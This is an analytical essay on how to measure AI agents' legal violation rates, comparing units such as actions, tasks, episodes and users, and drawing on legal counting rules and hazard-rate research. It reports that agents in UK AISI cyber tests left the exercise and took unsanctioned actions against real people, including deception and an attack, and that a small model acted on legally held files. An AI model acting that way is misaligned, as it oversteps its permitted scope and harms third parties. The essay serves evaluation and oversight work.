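# Choosing the denominator for AI agent violation rates: actions, tasks, episodes or users

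## What is a violation rate, and why does its unit matter?

A violation rate measures how often an AI agent breaks the law. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal somebody gave it by taking actions such as opening web pages, sending messages, making payments and running code, often over many steps. To calculate the rate, an evaluator divides the number of violations by a denominator, which can be the number of actions the agent took, tasks people gave it, stretches of time it worked or people it worked for. The same conduct produces very different percentages depending on the denominator, so anyone who wants to certify agents as law-abiding enough to use has to choose the unit as well as the acceptable rate.

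### One incident, several rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, set agents built on seven models to solve cybersecurity challenges inside simulated networks. It gave them open internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) reports 122 runs, where a run is one attempt at a test task. In 10 of them, an agent left the exercise and took unsanctioned action on the live internet, against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

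Three figures correctly describe how often the agents misbehaved: 8.2% of runs (10 of 122), 0.16 violating actions per run (19 over 122 runs), and 29% of models (two of seven).

AISI also gives the number of runs for the two models concerned and reports that both of Sol's actions occurred in a single run. That leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5 and 44 runs, none affected, for the other five models combined. The other figures in the table are calculated from these counts.

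| Model | Runs | Runs affected | Share of runs affected | Unsanctioned actions | Mean actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 | 0.16 |

The pooled 8.2% doesn't describe any of the models. It also depends partly on how AISI divided the runs among them, because Mythos 5 got more than a third. If all seven models had got the same number of runs and each had kept its own rate of misbehavior, the pooled share would have been about 3.4%.

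The incident report doesn't give the agents' total number of actions, so nobody can calculate from it what fraction was unsanctioned. If the average run contained 200 actions, the fraction would be about 0.08%; if it contained 1,000, it would be under 0.02%. (Both run lengths are invented.) The report doesn't give total hours worked either, so an hourly rate can't be calculated. A rate per user would be meaningless here because AISI was the only user.

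Even if the missing total were known, the 19 would be an awkward numerator for a rate per action, because AISI's "actions" are not all single steps. A reader's comment on security technologist Bruce Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) summarises the tables in AISI's longer technical report. According to this second-hand summary, the worst Mythos 5 run accounts for seven of the 19 events, and one of those seven is an entire multi-stage attack. A proper rate per action would have to count each step of that attack separately.

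The 122 runs cover two challenges, though AISI's incident report is unclear about this. It opens by mentioning one challenge repeated 122 times, but later describes a comparison between an existing test network and a new one. The technical report, as quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a post on the developer Simon Willison's blog, gives the total as 122 attempts "on two of AISI's cyber challenges". In a number of these runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a way that led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Agents also went out of bounds in some correctly configured runs, so the mistake doesn't explain every violation. But the 8.2% rate combines solvable tasks with apparently impossible ones, and the separate rates for each could be far apart.

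None of these figures is a violation rate in the legal sense, because AISI counted actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise, whether or not they were unlawful. GitHub, the code-hosting site that the agents used, confirmed a breach of its terms of service, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also notes, but a breach of terms is not necessarily a crime. Schneier, who read the prompt that AISI published, thinks the models may not have broken any rules and instead found loopholes in them. Some of the 19 actions could well be offences if a human did them, but others, such as looking up who maintains a public software project, ordinarily would not be. Counting legal violations would require checking each action against the relevant laws, and the total might be well below 19.

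We can also infer little from the numbers about agents in ordinary use. AISI tested configurations that the public cannot buy, and it says it does not yet know how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

### Law-following AI and its missing unit

The interest in legal violation rates, as opposed to rates of misbehaviour in general, owes much to a proposal from legal scholars. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and should require developers, at least for high-stakes uses such as government work, to design agents that rigorously obey the law. Such an agent refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The second kind of refusal is relevant to the AISI incident, in which the agents turned to deception while trying to finish the task, although AISI never told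 them to deceive anyone.

Strictly speaking, an AI agent cannot currently break the law, because the law applies only to persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares telling AIs to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, and proposes treating agents as "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. Until a legislature adopts something similar, a violation has to be defined hypothetically, as an act or omission by an agent that would break the law if a human did it.

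O'Keefe and colleagues propose testing AI agents before deployment in some high-stakes settings. A technical method would evaluate whether an agent is "sufficiently law following", and permission to deploy it would depend on "some minimal score". They think punishment after the fact has its place but will often fail. Lawbreaking by a capable agent may be hard to detect, particularly if the agent is deceptive, and causation may be hard to prove. The agent itself can't be imprisoned, and a company may not have the money to pay for the damage. Immunity doctrines also shield governments and officials from many lawsuits.

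Their milder suggestions depend on a similar measurement. Developers might have to disclose any evaluations of how reliably their agents follow the law. Government agents might refuse to deal with other agents that lack an ID showing that they meet a minimum score on law-following benchmarks. AI chips might block uncertified agents from running. But the minimum score has no stated unit, and an agent that follows the law in 99% of its actions may do so in far fewer than 99% of its tasks.

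Hardly anyone in this literature demands zero violations, the one standard for which the unit would not matter, since zero is zero in any unit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that, for at least some laws, an agent should probably sometimes be able to take actions that it predicts may be unlawful, because it can be difficult to predict how a law applies to particular facts and because legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. They also regard some laws as much more important than others (murder against jaywalking, in their example), which suggests that a single rate for all laws would be too crude.

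At a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, more than forty scholars discussed how strictly AI agents should obey the law. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) don't claim to record a consensus, and they leave the question open. Their tentative answer is that agents should probably not obey "perfectly", at least for many laws. They draw this from research on perfect enforcement: people resent flawless policing even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and automation can suddenly enforce rules far more aggressively than legislators intended.

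The question "How strictly?" combines latitude and error, which a certifier would want to separate. Latitude covers the cases where the designers accept that the agent may go ahead despite some legal risk. Error covers the cases where the agent misreads the law or fails to act on what it knows. A plain violation rate adds the two together, so an agent with generous latitude and excellent judgement could have the same rate as a strict agent that makes many mistakes.

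In their conclusion, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law should expect agents to obey it at least as rigorously as it expects humans to. This standard is attractive, but turning it into a threshold would require a human violation rate with the same denominator as the agent's. The workshop's discussion of testing doesn't supply a denominator either. It lists five things to check about a benchmark: whether the test inputs resemble real-world ones, how subjective the right answers are, whether the benchmark stays stable over time, whether it could leak into training data, and whether developers could game it in other ways. A benchmark could pass all five checks and still have its results reported in a unit that hides most of the lawbreaking.

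### The units, in one booking

Suppose Maria asks an agent to get her to a conference in Lisbon and back for under €600.

The agent reserves a seat on a flight, pays for it and writes to a hotel. Each of these is an **action**, one step by which the agent affects something outside itself. An action is usually a single tool call, an instruction the model sends to another program such as a booking site. The whole assignment, getting Maria to Lisbon and back, is a **task**. The agent then goes straight on to rebook a colleague's train and file an expense claim before it stops. This continuous stretch of work from start to stop is an **episode**, and here it covers three tasks. If a certifier tested the agent on the Lisbon booking, each attempt would be a **run**, the test counterpart of an episode. The **user** is the person or organisation the agent acts for, counted over a stated period. Here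 that could be Maria or her firm, and a certificate would have to specify which.

Now suppose the agent can't find a fare within the budget, so it falsely claims that Maria is a student and buys a discounted ticket. This would probably be fraud if a human knowingly did it, so it is a **violation**, even though Maria never asked for it. Omissions count too, such as when the agent fills in a visa form and leaves out information that the law requires her to disclose.

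A **certified threshold** is the highest violation rate at which an agent may still pass as law-following. Say the threshold is 1%, a typical booking takes 50 actions, and a typical user makes 20 bookings a year. If the 1% applies to actions, the agent can pass with an average of one violation in every two bookings. If it applies to tasks, one booking in a hundred may contain a violation. If it applies to users over a year, one user in a hundred may suffer a violation, which could mean as few as one affected booking in 2,000. Few people who would be comfortable with the per-user threshold would accept the per-action one.

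### Mean count and share affected

Once the unit is chosen, the violation rate can be either the mean count, which is the total number of violations divided by the number of units, or the share affected, which is the proportion of units with at least one violation.

Imagine that Maria's agent handles 100 bookings and commits ten violations. If all ten fall in one disastrous booking, the mean is 0.1 violations per booking and the share affected is 1%. If they fall in ten different bookings, the mean is still 0.1 but the share is 10%. The link between the two measures is simple:

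mean count = share affected × average number of violations per affected unit

For AISI's runs this gives 8.2% × 1.9 = 0.16 violations per run. Reporting that as "16% of runs" would nearly double the true share. Unlike a share, a mean can also exceed 1, or 100%, when there are more violations than units.

A single extreme run can change the mean number of violations per run much more than the share of runs with a violation. If the comment under Schneier's post is right that one run held seven of the 19 events, removing that run lowers the mean from 0.16 to 0.10, but the share only from 8.2% to 7.4%. Whether the share's stability is an advantage depends on what the certifier cares about. The share counts only the first violation in each run, so an agent that has lied once in a booking can keep lying without raising it. The mean includes the repeated lies, so it seems like the better measure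 if each lie has its own victim.

The mean, however, depends on the rule for telling one violation from the next. AISI says that its 19 cases "were not separate incidents" but clustered into a few connected behaviours, and that they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Counting behaviours instead of actions would give a much lower mean from the same transcripts, while the number of affected runs would stay at ten. The ten runs were not wholly separate either, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left in public. For a legal violation rate, the rule has to come from how the law separates one offence from the next, not from how the evaluator catalogues them.

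## How does the law count one violation?

Like the denominator, a count of violations needs a unit. Lawyers call this the **unit of prosecution**, meaning the amount of conduct that makes up one offence. It determines how many charges a prosecutor can bring for the same events. Legislatures set it statute by statute and often leave it unclear.

### Two women, one trip

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. United States* (1955) concerned a man who had transported two women between states for prostitution, on the same trip and in the same vehicle. The Mann Act punishes anyone who transports "any woman or girl" across state lines for that purpose. Prosecutors brought one count for each woman, Bell pleaded guilty to both, and the trial court gave him two consecutive sentences of two and a half years each. Bell argued that he had committed only one offence because he had made only one trip. The court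 of appeals disagreed, reasoning that his unlawful purpose was personal to each woman even though there was only one journey.

The Supreme Court sided with Bell. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress could have made each woman a separate offence but hadn't said so, and that a skilled lawyer could reasonably argue for either reading. In such a case, judges should resolve the doubt "against turning a single transaction into multiple offenses". Three justices dissented. They thought Congress had plainly meant to protect each woman and surely hadn't intended to make things easier for people who transport many at once.

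A bus carrying 40 women is one offence under the majority's rule and 40 under the dissent's. The majority's default when a statute is vague, known as lenity, protects people from extra punishment that the legislature never clearly authorised. That reason doesn't apply to a certifier, because recording 40 violations instead of one doesn't send anyone to prison, whereas an undercount could get an unreliable agent certified.

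### Emails, calls and days

Congress was more explicit about what counts as one violation for spam. Under the CAN-SPAM Act, the US law on commercial email, state attorneys general can seek up to $250 in damages per violation, and every separately addressed unlawful message is a violation. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts robocalls, lets people claim $500 per violation, and courts count each unlawful call as a violation.

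Some laws count violations by time. Under the FTC Act, each day that a company continuously fails to comply with a Federal Trade Commission rule is a separate violation. A shop that leaves a required notice off its website for 30 days has committed 30 violations, regardless of how many people visited the site.

### Fingerprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before collecting someone's fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are greater. But many employees clock in with a fingerprint every working day, and for years it was unclear whether such an employee had suffered one violation or thousands.

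Latrina Cothron scanned her fingerprint to use the computer system at White Castle, her employer. When she sued, the courts had to decide whether her claim arose only with the first scan, which would have made the suit too late, or with every scan. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court chose every scan by a vote of four to three. White Castle warned that damages for the whole class could exceed $17 billion, but the majority found the statute's text clear and invited the legislature to address the consequences. The court refused to rehear the case that July. Three justices dissented, calling the per-scan reading a threat to the survival of businesses in Illinois, the National Law Review reported.

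The legislature responded within a year and a half. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769* (2024), a company that repeatedly discloses the same person's biometric data to the same recipient, using the same method of collection, "has committed a single violation", and the person can recover at most once. A parallel clause treats repeated collection the same way.

The unit is a little narrower than one person, although people usually describe this as counting per person. Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026) point out in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* that a second collection method or a second recipient may expose the employer to separate liability. So an employee who gives a fingerprint at the gate and a face scan at the office door might have two claims to damages.

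The amendment didn't specify whether it covered lawsuits already under way, and several judges decided that it didn't. The Seventh Circuit overturned three of those rulings in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* on 1 April 2026. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleges that the railroad scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million, but under the amendment he can get $5,000 for all those scans.

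The Seventh Circuit reached this result by distinguishing claims from violations. It read *Cothron* as settling only when a claim arises, which matters for deadlines. The word "violation" appears in a different part of the Act, the damages provision, which the legislature amended without changing the duty to get consent. A plaintiff can therefore have thousands of claims but recover damages only once.

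The law therefore gives an evaluator two counts of the same conduct in Clay. There was one violation, as the amended Act uses the word, but the railroad did what the Act forbids 1,500 times. The count of one measures what the railroad may have to pay. A violation rate is about behaviour, so 1,500, which measures how the railroad behaved, seems like the better entry.

Clay and the other plaintiffs also argued that a company loses its financial reason to stop if repeated scans cost nothing extra. The court replied that Illinois law treats changes to a remedy as procedural, even though every such change affects behaviour. That may be right about Illinois law, but a certifier who adopted the same cap would still face the incentive problem, because an agent's developer would gain nothing by preventing the second breach.

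For scans made before August 2024, the number of recoveries could still depend on whether a state or federal court hears the case. The Seventh Circuit, a federal court, was predicting how Illinois's highest court would rule, so its decision binds federal trial courts in the circuit but not the state's courts. Several state courts had already ruled the other way, according to Mondaq's *BIPA amendment precluding per scan recovery held retroactive*. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively*, written after *Clay*, notes that no Illinois appellate court had yet addressed the question.

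Counting per person can still produce very large sums. *Union Pacific Loses Bid To Block BIPA Class Claims* (Bott, 2026) reports that a federal judge certified a class of more than 22,000 truck drivers against Union Pacific in August 2026. One award of $5,000 each would come to $110 million. If every driver had scanned as often as Clay says he did, counting per scan would bring the total to $165 billion. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports a claim of up to $32.5 billion under the same Act. A per-person count could reach that sum, since it equals 6.5 million awards of $5,000 and Illinois has fewer than 13 million people.

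### One tool call, 5,000 emails

Suppose Maria's firm asks its agent to advertise a conference. The agent writes a message and uses a mailing program to send it to 5,000 addresses in a single tool call. The emails have no unsubscribe option or postal address, both of which CAN-SPAM requires. Each email counts as a violation, so one action, in one task for one user, produces 5,000 violations.

Suppose the mailing is part of a larger trial in which the agent carries out 50 tasks of 50 actions each, or 2,500 actions in total, and does nothing else wrong.

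| What counts as one violation | Violations | Mean per action | Mean per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defect in each email | 10,000 | 4 | 200 |
| Each email (CAN-SPAM) | 5,000 | 2 | 100 |
| Each unlawful tool call | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Each day with a breach | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

On the CAN-SPAM count, the agent averages two violations per action, or 200%, although 2,499 of its 2,500 actions were lawful. A certifier who had set a threshold of 1% presumably meant a different measure.

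In every row, 0.04% of actions and 2% of tasks are affected, so 5,000 unlawful emails get no more weight than one false claim to be a student.

The share of actions that are unlawful also depends on how the software is designed. If the mailing program accepted only one address at a time, the agent would need 5,000 tool calls to send the same emails. The trial would then contain 7,499 actions, and 67% of them would be unlawful instead of 0.04%. The mean number of violations per action would fall from 2 to 0.67. The same people would still receive the same emails, and the share of tasks with a violation would still be 2%.

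### Harder cases

**Omissions** leave no action to count. BIPA requires companies that hold biometric data to publish a policy for destroying it, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2024) notes that a company breaches this duty "once or not at all". If an agent manages a firm's records and never publishes the policy, its log of tool calls has no entry for the breach, so an evaluator who reviews the log action by action will miss it. An evaluator who does spot it will add one to the numerator of a rate per action and nothing to the denominator. Dividing missed duties by the number of occasions when a duty applied would make more sense, but somebody would have to list those occasions before the test begins.

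Under some statutes, an omission becomes a violation only when a later action follows it. A sender who ignores an unsubscribe request violates CAN-SPAM only by emailing the person again more than ten business days after the request. An evaluator can count violations of these laws from the log of the agent's actions, provided that the evaluator can also see the earlier request.

A **continuing breach** can count as one violation or many. Going 30 days without a required policy is one violation if the duty can be breached only once, and 30 if each day counts. Counting is harder in a test, because a two-hour run may capture only the start of a breach that would otherwise last until somebody noticed.

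An opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCray v. U.S.* (1972) raised a similar problem under the Mann Act. A man and a woman had moved around the country in one continuous enterprise, and the question was whether he committed a new offence each time they crossed a state line. An agent could similarly pursue one fraud over several weeks, stopping and restarting along the way. If an evaluator counted a new violation in each episode, the total would depend partly on how often the agent restarted.

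Attempts are often crimes too, although courts generally won't convict someone of both an attempt and the completed offence. Suppose an agent tries 40 wrong passwords on an account it has no right to enter, then gets in with the 41st. The agent has made 41 tool calls, but a prosecutor would probably charge one break-in. If all 41 passwords had failed, the prosecutor would probably charge one attempt.

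A certifier shouldn't discount failed attempts. A failed login may have more to do with the strength of the password than with the agent's respect for the law, and the next account might be easier to enter. CAN-SPAM's damages rule covers unlawful messages addressed to a state's residents as well as those they receive, so an email that bounces can count in full.

**One act can break several laws.** In *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court held that a single sale of morphine could be two offences, because each of the two provisions required proof of a fact that the other did not. BIPA cases raise the same issue. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the trial judge in John Gregg's lawsuit, later one of the three appeals in *Clay*, initially allowed one award under each of three subsections, for a maximum of $15,000. She later changed her mind about whether the amendment covered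 his case, and the Seventh Circuit reversed her on that point. Counting repeated scans as one violation therefore doesn't necessarily mean counting breaches of different duties as one.

**A series of lawful steps can be unlawful as a whole.** American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split up a sum to avoid the report. Suppose an agent that keeps a shop's accounts arranges three cash deposits of $9,000 to avoid the report. Each deposit would be legal on its own, so a reviewer would find the one violation only by looking at the whole task. In *United States v. Davenport* (1991), a federal appeals court likewise treated the splitting, rather than each deposit, as the crime. Even a review of whole tasks could miss the violation if the shop's owner gave the agent each deposit as a separate task.

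### The statute's unit or an audit unit

One argument for following each statute's own unit is that legislatures have the authority to choose it. If Congress decided that every unlawful email is a violation, an evaluator who counts 5,000 of them as one violation is replacing Congress's judgement with their own. Another argument is that statutory units make it easier to compare AI agents with humans. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to have legal duties about as broad as those of humans, and anyone comparing the two will need to count their offences in the same way. Enforcement records for humans are likely to follow the statutory units, at least where those units are clear.

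Adding the counts together causes a problem. Suppose an agent sends the 5,000 emails and also commits one act of extortion, for a total of 5,001. A developer could lower that total far more by fixing the mailing template than by eliminating the extortion, which would reduce it by only 0.02%.

Statutory counts are also unstable. A certifier who had counted BIPA violations by the number of recoveries would have had to change Clay's entry from 1,500 to one after the 2026 ruling, although the railroad's past conduct had not changed. When the unit is unclear, evaluators would have to guess how courts will rule on questions that split the justices in both *Bell* and *Cothron*.

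Auditors can avoid most of this by using a uniform unit. For example, they could count one violation for each legal provision an agent breaks in a single decision, no matter how many emails, scans or days follow. The conference mailing would then be two violations, one for the missing unsubscribe option and one for the missing address. A similar mailing the following week would add two more. The 41 passwords would count as one violation, and so would the three deposits together. A missed duty would count once for each time the agent should have acted.

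The main weakness of this unit is that transcripts don't mark where one decision ends and another begins. Two evaluators could divide the same transcript differently, so a certifier would need written rules and some evidence that independent evaluators reach similar totals. The unit also ignores scale: an agent that spams five people gets the same count as one that spams 5,000. (The number of people affected needs a count of its own.)

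I think a certifier should use the audit unit for the threshold and record the statutory count next to it. The threshold would then stay comparable across laws and over time, and regulators could still see how many offences a human might have faced. Courts already count the same conduct in more than one way. A judge can treat Clay's 1,500 scans as 1,500 claims when checking the filing deadline and as one recovery when calculating damages.

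## How does a rate per action become a rate per task, episode or user?

Suppose an evaluator finds that an agent commits one violation per million actions. A person about to give the agent access to their email and bank account might want to know how likely it is to break the law on their behalf this year. If every action carries the same risk regardless of what came before, that probability can be calculated from the rate per action and the number of actions the agent will take in the year. But violations may come in bunches or fall mostly on a few users, and the risk may grow as an episode goes on. Agents with the same rate per action can then have very different rates per user.

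### Independent actions

Call the chance of a violation in one action p. The chance that the action is lawful is then 1 − p. If actions are independent, meaning that a violation in one makes a violation in the next neither more nor less likely, the chance that two actions are both lawful is (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance that n actions are all lawful is (1 − p)^n, and the remainder is the chance of at least one violation:

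share affected = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a unit (a task, episode or user) includes n independent actions, each with probability p of a violation. When np is far below 1, the chance of at least one violation in the unit is almost exactly np. As np gets close to 1, it overestimates that chance, because it counts a unit with two violations twice. With a 1% risk per action, 69 actions give an np of 69%, but the chance of at least one violation is only 50%.

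A hypothetical agent service has 10 million users. A task takes 50 actions, an episode covers four tasks, and each user starts five episodes a week. The agent commits one violation per million actions.

| Unit | Actions | np | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 50 | 0.005% | 0.005% (5 in 100,000) |
| Episode | 200 | 0.02% | 0.02% (2 in 10,000) |
| User, one week | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
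| User, one year | 52,000 | 5.2% | 5.1% |

All four rows describe the same agent, but most people would probably find 5 violations in 100,000 tasks reassuring and one in 20 users affected each year alarming. With 10 million users, the second rate means about 500,000 users affected each year.

A certifier can also run the formula backwards, to find the rate per action that a given threshold allows:

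p = 1 − (1 − share affected)^(1/n)

A threshold of 1% of tasks allows the agent about one violation per 5,000 actions, while a threshold of 1% of users a year allows only about one per 5.2 million. The hypothetical agent commits one violation per million actions, so its rate is 200 times lower than the per-task threshold allows and about five times higher than the per-user threshold allows.

### Violations that come in bunches

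The mean number of violations per unit is np even if the violations aren't independent, because averages still add. But when violations bunch together, a smaller share of units has at least one, as in the example of the 100 bookings. There are good reasons to expect bunching. If Maria's agent falsely claims that she is a student and isn't caught, it may well make the same claim about her colleague when it books the colleague's train an hour later.

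Suppose every episode of the service that has any violations has ten. The agent still commits one violation per million actions, but the share of episodes with a violation falls from 20 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The share of users affected in a year falls from 5.1% to about 0.5%. The share of tasks affected falls by a factor of 10 if all ten violations occur in one task, but only by a factor of 2.5 if they are spread across all four tasks in the episode.

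The formula still works here if p is the chance of a *first* violation at each action rather than the average rate. When violations come in bunches of ten, a first violation happens about once per ten million actions. An evaluator who uses the average rate in the formula will overstate the share of affected episodes tenfold.

Violations can be bunched into episodes to different degrees even when the rate per step is almost the same. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents to play a survival game in which killing harmless animals earns points but counts as a violation. One agent lost nearly all credit for an episode once it had killed more than one animal. For another, they penalised killings just enough to keep the average per episode under a limit. The two agents had similar scores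 and almost the same violation rate, 1.7 and 1.6 per 1,000 steps, but the first killed more than one animal in 0.4% of episodes and the second in 1.3%.

A third agent, trained with a fixed penalty per killing, did so in 13.8% of episodes. That comparison is harder to interpret because this agent's rate per step was also nearly twice as high. The experiment shows that the training method can change how violations cluster while leaving the average rate nearly unchanged. But these are small agents in one game, so we can't infer from them how strongly a language model's violations cluster.

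### Risk that falls on a few users

Violations can also concentrate on particular people. Suppose the only users affected are the 1% who work in a trade with an obscure licensing law that the agent always gets wrong. For the overall rate to stay at one per million actions, the rate for this 1% must be one per 10,000. Each of them then experiences 5.2 violations a year on average, and 99.4% of them experience at least one, so about 1% of all users are affected in a year.

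| Arrangement of violations | Episodes affected | Users affected in a week | Users affected in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same risk for everyone | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Ten to an affected episode | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| All on 1% of users | 0.02% | 0.095% | 1% |

The share of users affected each week barely changes when the violations are concentrated on 1% of users, because even those users rarely experience two violations in the same week. An evaluator who watched the service for a week could easily conclude that everyone faced the same risk and predict a yearly share five times too high. To find the mistake, the evaluator would have to follow users for longer and notice that the same ones kept being affected.

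At a given average rate, variation in p among users always lowers the share affected, because repeat violations add nothing to the share and are most common where p is high. The function 1 − (1 − p)^n is concave in p, so it rises more slowly as p grows. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the users' individual chances of being affected is therefore lower than the chance calculated from their average p.

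Uneven risk lowers the share of users affected by an amount that depends on whether any user's np gets close to 1. If half the service's users faced no risk and the other half faced double, the share affected in a year would fall only slightly, from 5.1% to 4.9%.

The chance of at least one violation over several requests can depend on whether they involve the same item or different ones. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that act as a last check on a user's device, deciding item by item whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. Some items were off limits, for example because a file was under a legal hold. In one set-up, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly acted on the forbidden item in 58 of 192 episodes, or 30%. At that average rate, ten requests about ten different forbidden items would produce at least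 one violation 97% of the time. When the same item came up ten times, each time in a fresh session, the chance was only about 43% by the researchers' estimate, and 45% when they measured it on new items, because the model acted on some items repeatedly and on others almost never.

The correct conversion therefore depends on how much a user's requests vary. The 97% figure suits someone whose requests keep changing, and 45% suits someone who asks for the same thing every week.

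The share affected can't exceed the mean number of violations per task, episode or user, however the violations are distributed. The service's users average 0.052 violations a year, so at most 5.2% of them are affected annually. The independence formula gives 5.1%, close to that maximum, so assuming independence is the cautious choice when the average rate is known. But the average has to come from work like the agent's real work, and a rate from short tests may not hold in long episodes.

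### Does the risk change as the agent works?

In statistics, the **hazard** is the chance of a violation at a given action if there has been none so far. The formula for independent actions applies when the hazard is constant. If the hazard changes from one action to the next, the evaluator has to multiply the chances of avoiding a violation at each action.

Suppose the service's hazard is one in a million during the first task of an episode and doubles with each further task. By the fourth task it is eight in a million, and 7.5 in 10,000 episodes contain a violation. A certifier who tested only single tasks would predict 2 in 10,000.

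Most research on hazards in AI agents concerns failure at tasks rather than lawbreaking. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks agents can complete by the time a human would need. He found that the results were explained well by a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each human minute of the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks.

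Under the model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a half-life of 59 minutes, that is 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall. For every model, the best fit had a falling hazard, as if an agent that had survived the start of a task was less likely to fail later. This persuaded Ord, who accepted in his February 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all.

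But the average risk could fall even if the risk within each task stays constant. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 1%. The average risk among surviving attempts starts at 5.5% per minute and falls to 1.5% after half an hour, because by then most attempts at the hard tasks have failed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length can never rule out even a hazard that rises within each task.

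Zhao instead compared repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task should be as likely as succeeding once at a 60-minute task, because both require going 60 minutes without failing. If the two short successes are more likely, the hazard must be higher in the second half of the long task than in the first. In METR's data on repeated runs, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling hazard for any model, but did find signs of a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases.

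That evidence is fragile. In the newer release, the signs of a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that humans had been timed on. The method also treats a 60-minute task as a 30-minute task that goes on for longer, but longer tasks may be harder from the first minute.

The assumption that errors are independent predicts some test results poorly. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents work through chains of jobs that involve calling other programs. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the jobs when given one at a time. If errors were independent, it would have completed about 35% of 20-job chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of the gap comes from lenient grading, since an agent could pass a chain without passing every check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law" and finds that long runs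 tend to go either fine or catastrophically wrong. If lawbreaking follows that pattern, violations will often be bunched together in the same runs.

### From failed tasks to broken laws

A certifier shouldn't apply these findings to violations without separate evidence. An agent that writes a bug can fix it before finishing, and the task still counts as a success, but an agent that cancels a fraudulent purchase has still committed the fraud. Recovery could therefore make the hazard of failure fall over a task while the hazard of a violation stays level or rises. Failure can also prevent violations, because an agent stuck at the login page never reaches the payment form.

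Curves fitted mostly to success rates near 50% also provide very little information about events as rare as the violations in the example. The service there avoids violations in 99.995% of tasks. Ord points out that even at a 99% success rate, METR's curve and the Weibull curve give maximum task lengths that differ by a factor of 20, though both fit the data about equally well.

Some studies measure violations directly. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran agents 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. After each step, they graded the agent's situation on a five-level scale: "safe", "mild", "elevated", "critical" and "violated". The grade depended on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. For instance, an agent that had read confidential files and then sent an email would be graded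 "violated".

They then estimated the chance of moving from each level to every other level in one step. An agent at the safe level never moved directly to a violation. The chance of doing so was 13% per step from the mild level and 7% from the elevated and critical levels. For an agent that starts safe, multiplying these chances gives a hazard of zero at the first step, 5% at the second and about 9% at the fifth, then falling slowly towards 7%. Someone who tested only the first two steps would badly underestimate the hazard at later steps.

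These figures average over very different kinds of work:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% |

The 100% is probably too high. Dhodapkar and Pishori's labels record which tools an agent used but not what it wrote, so an agent that removed the confidential details before sending an email could still count as a violator.

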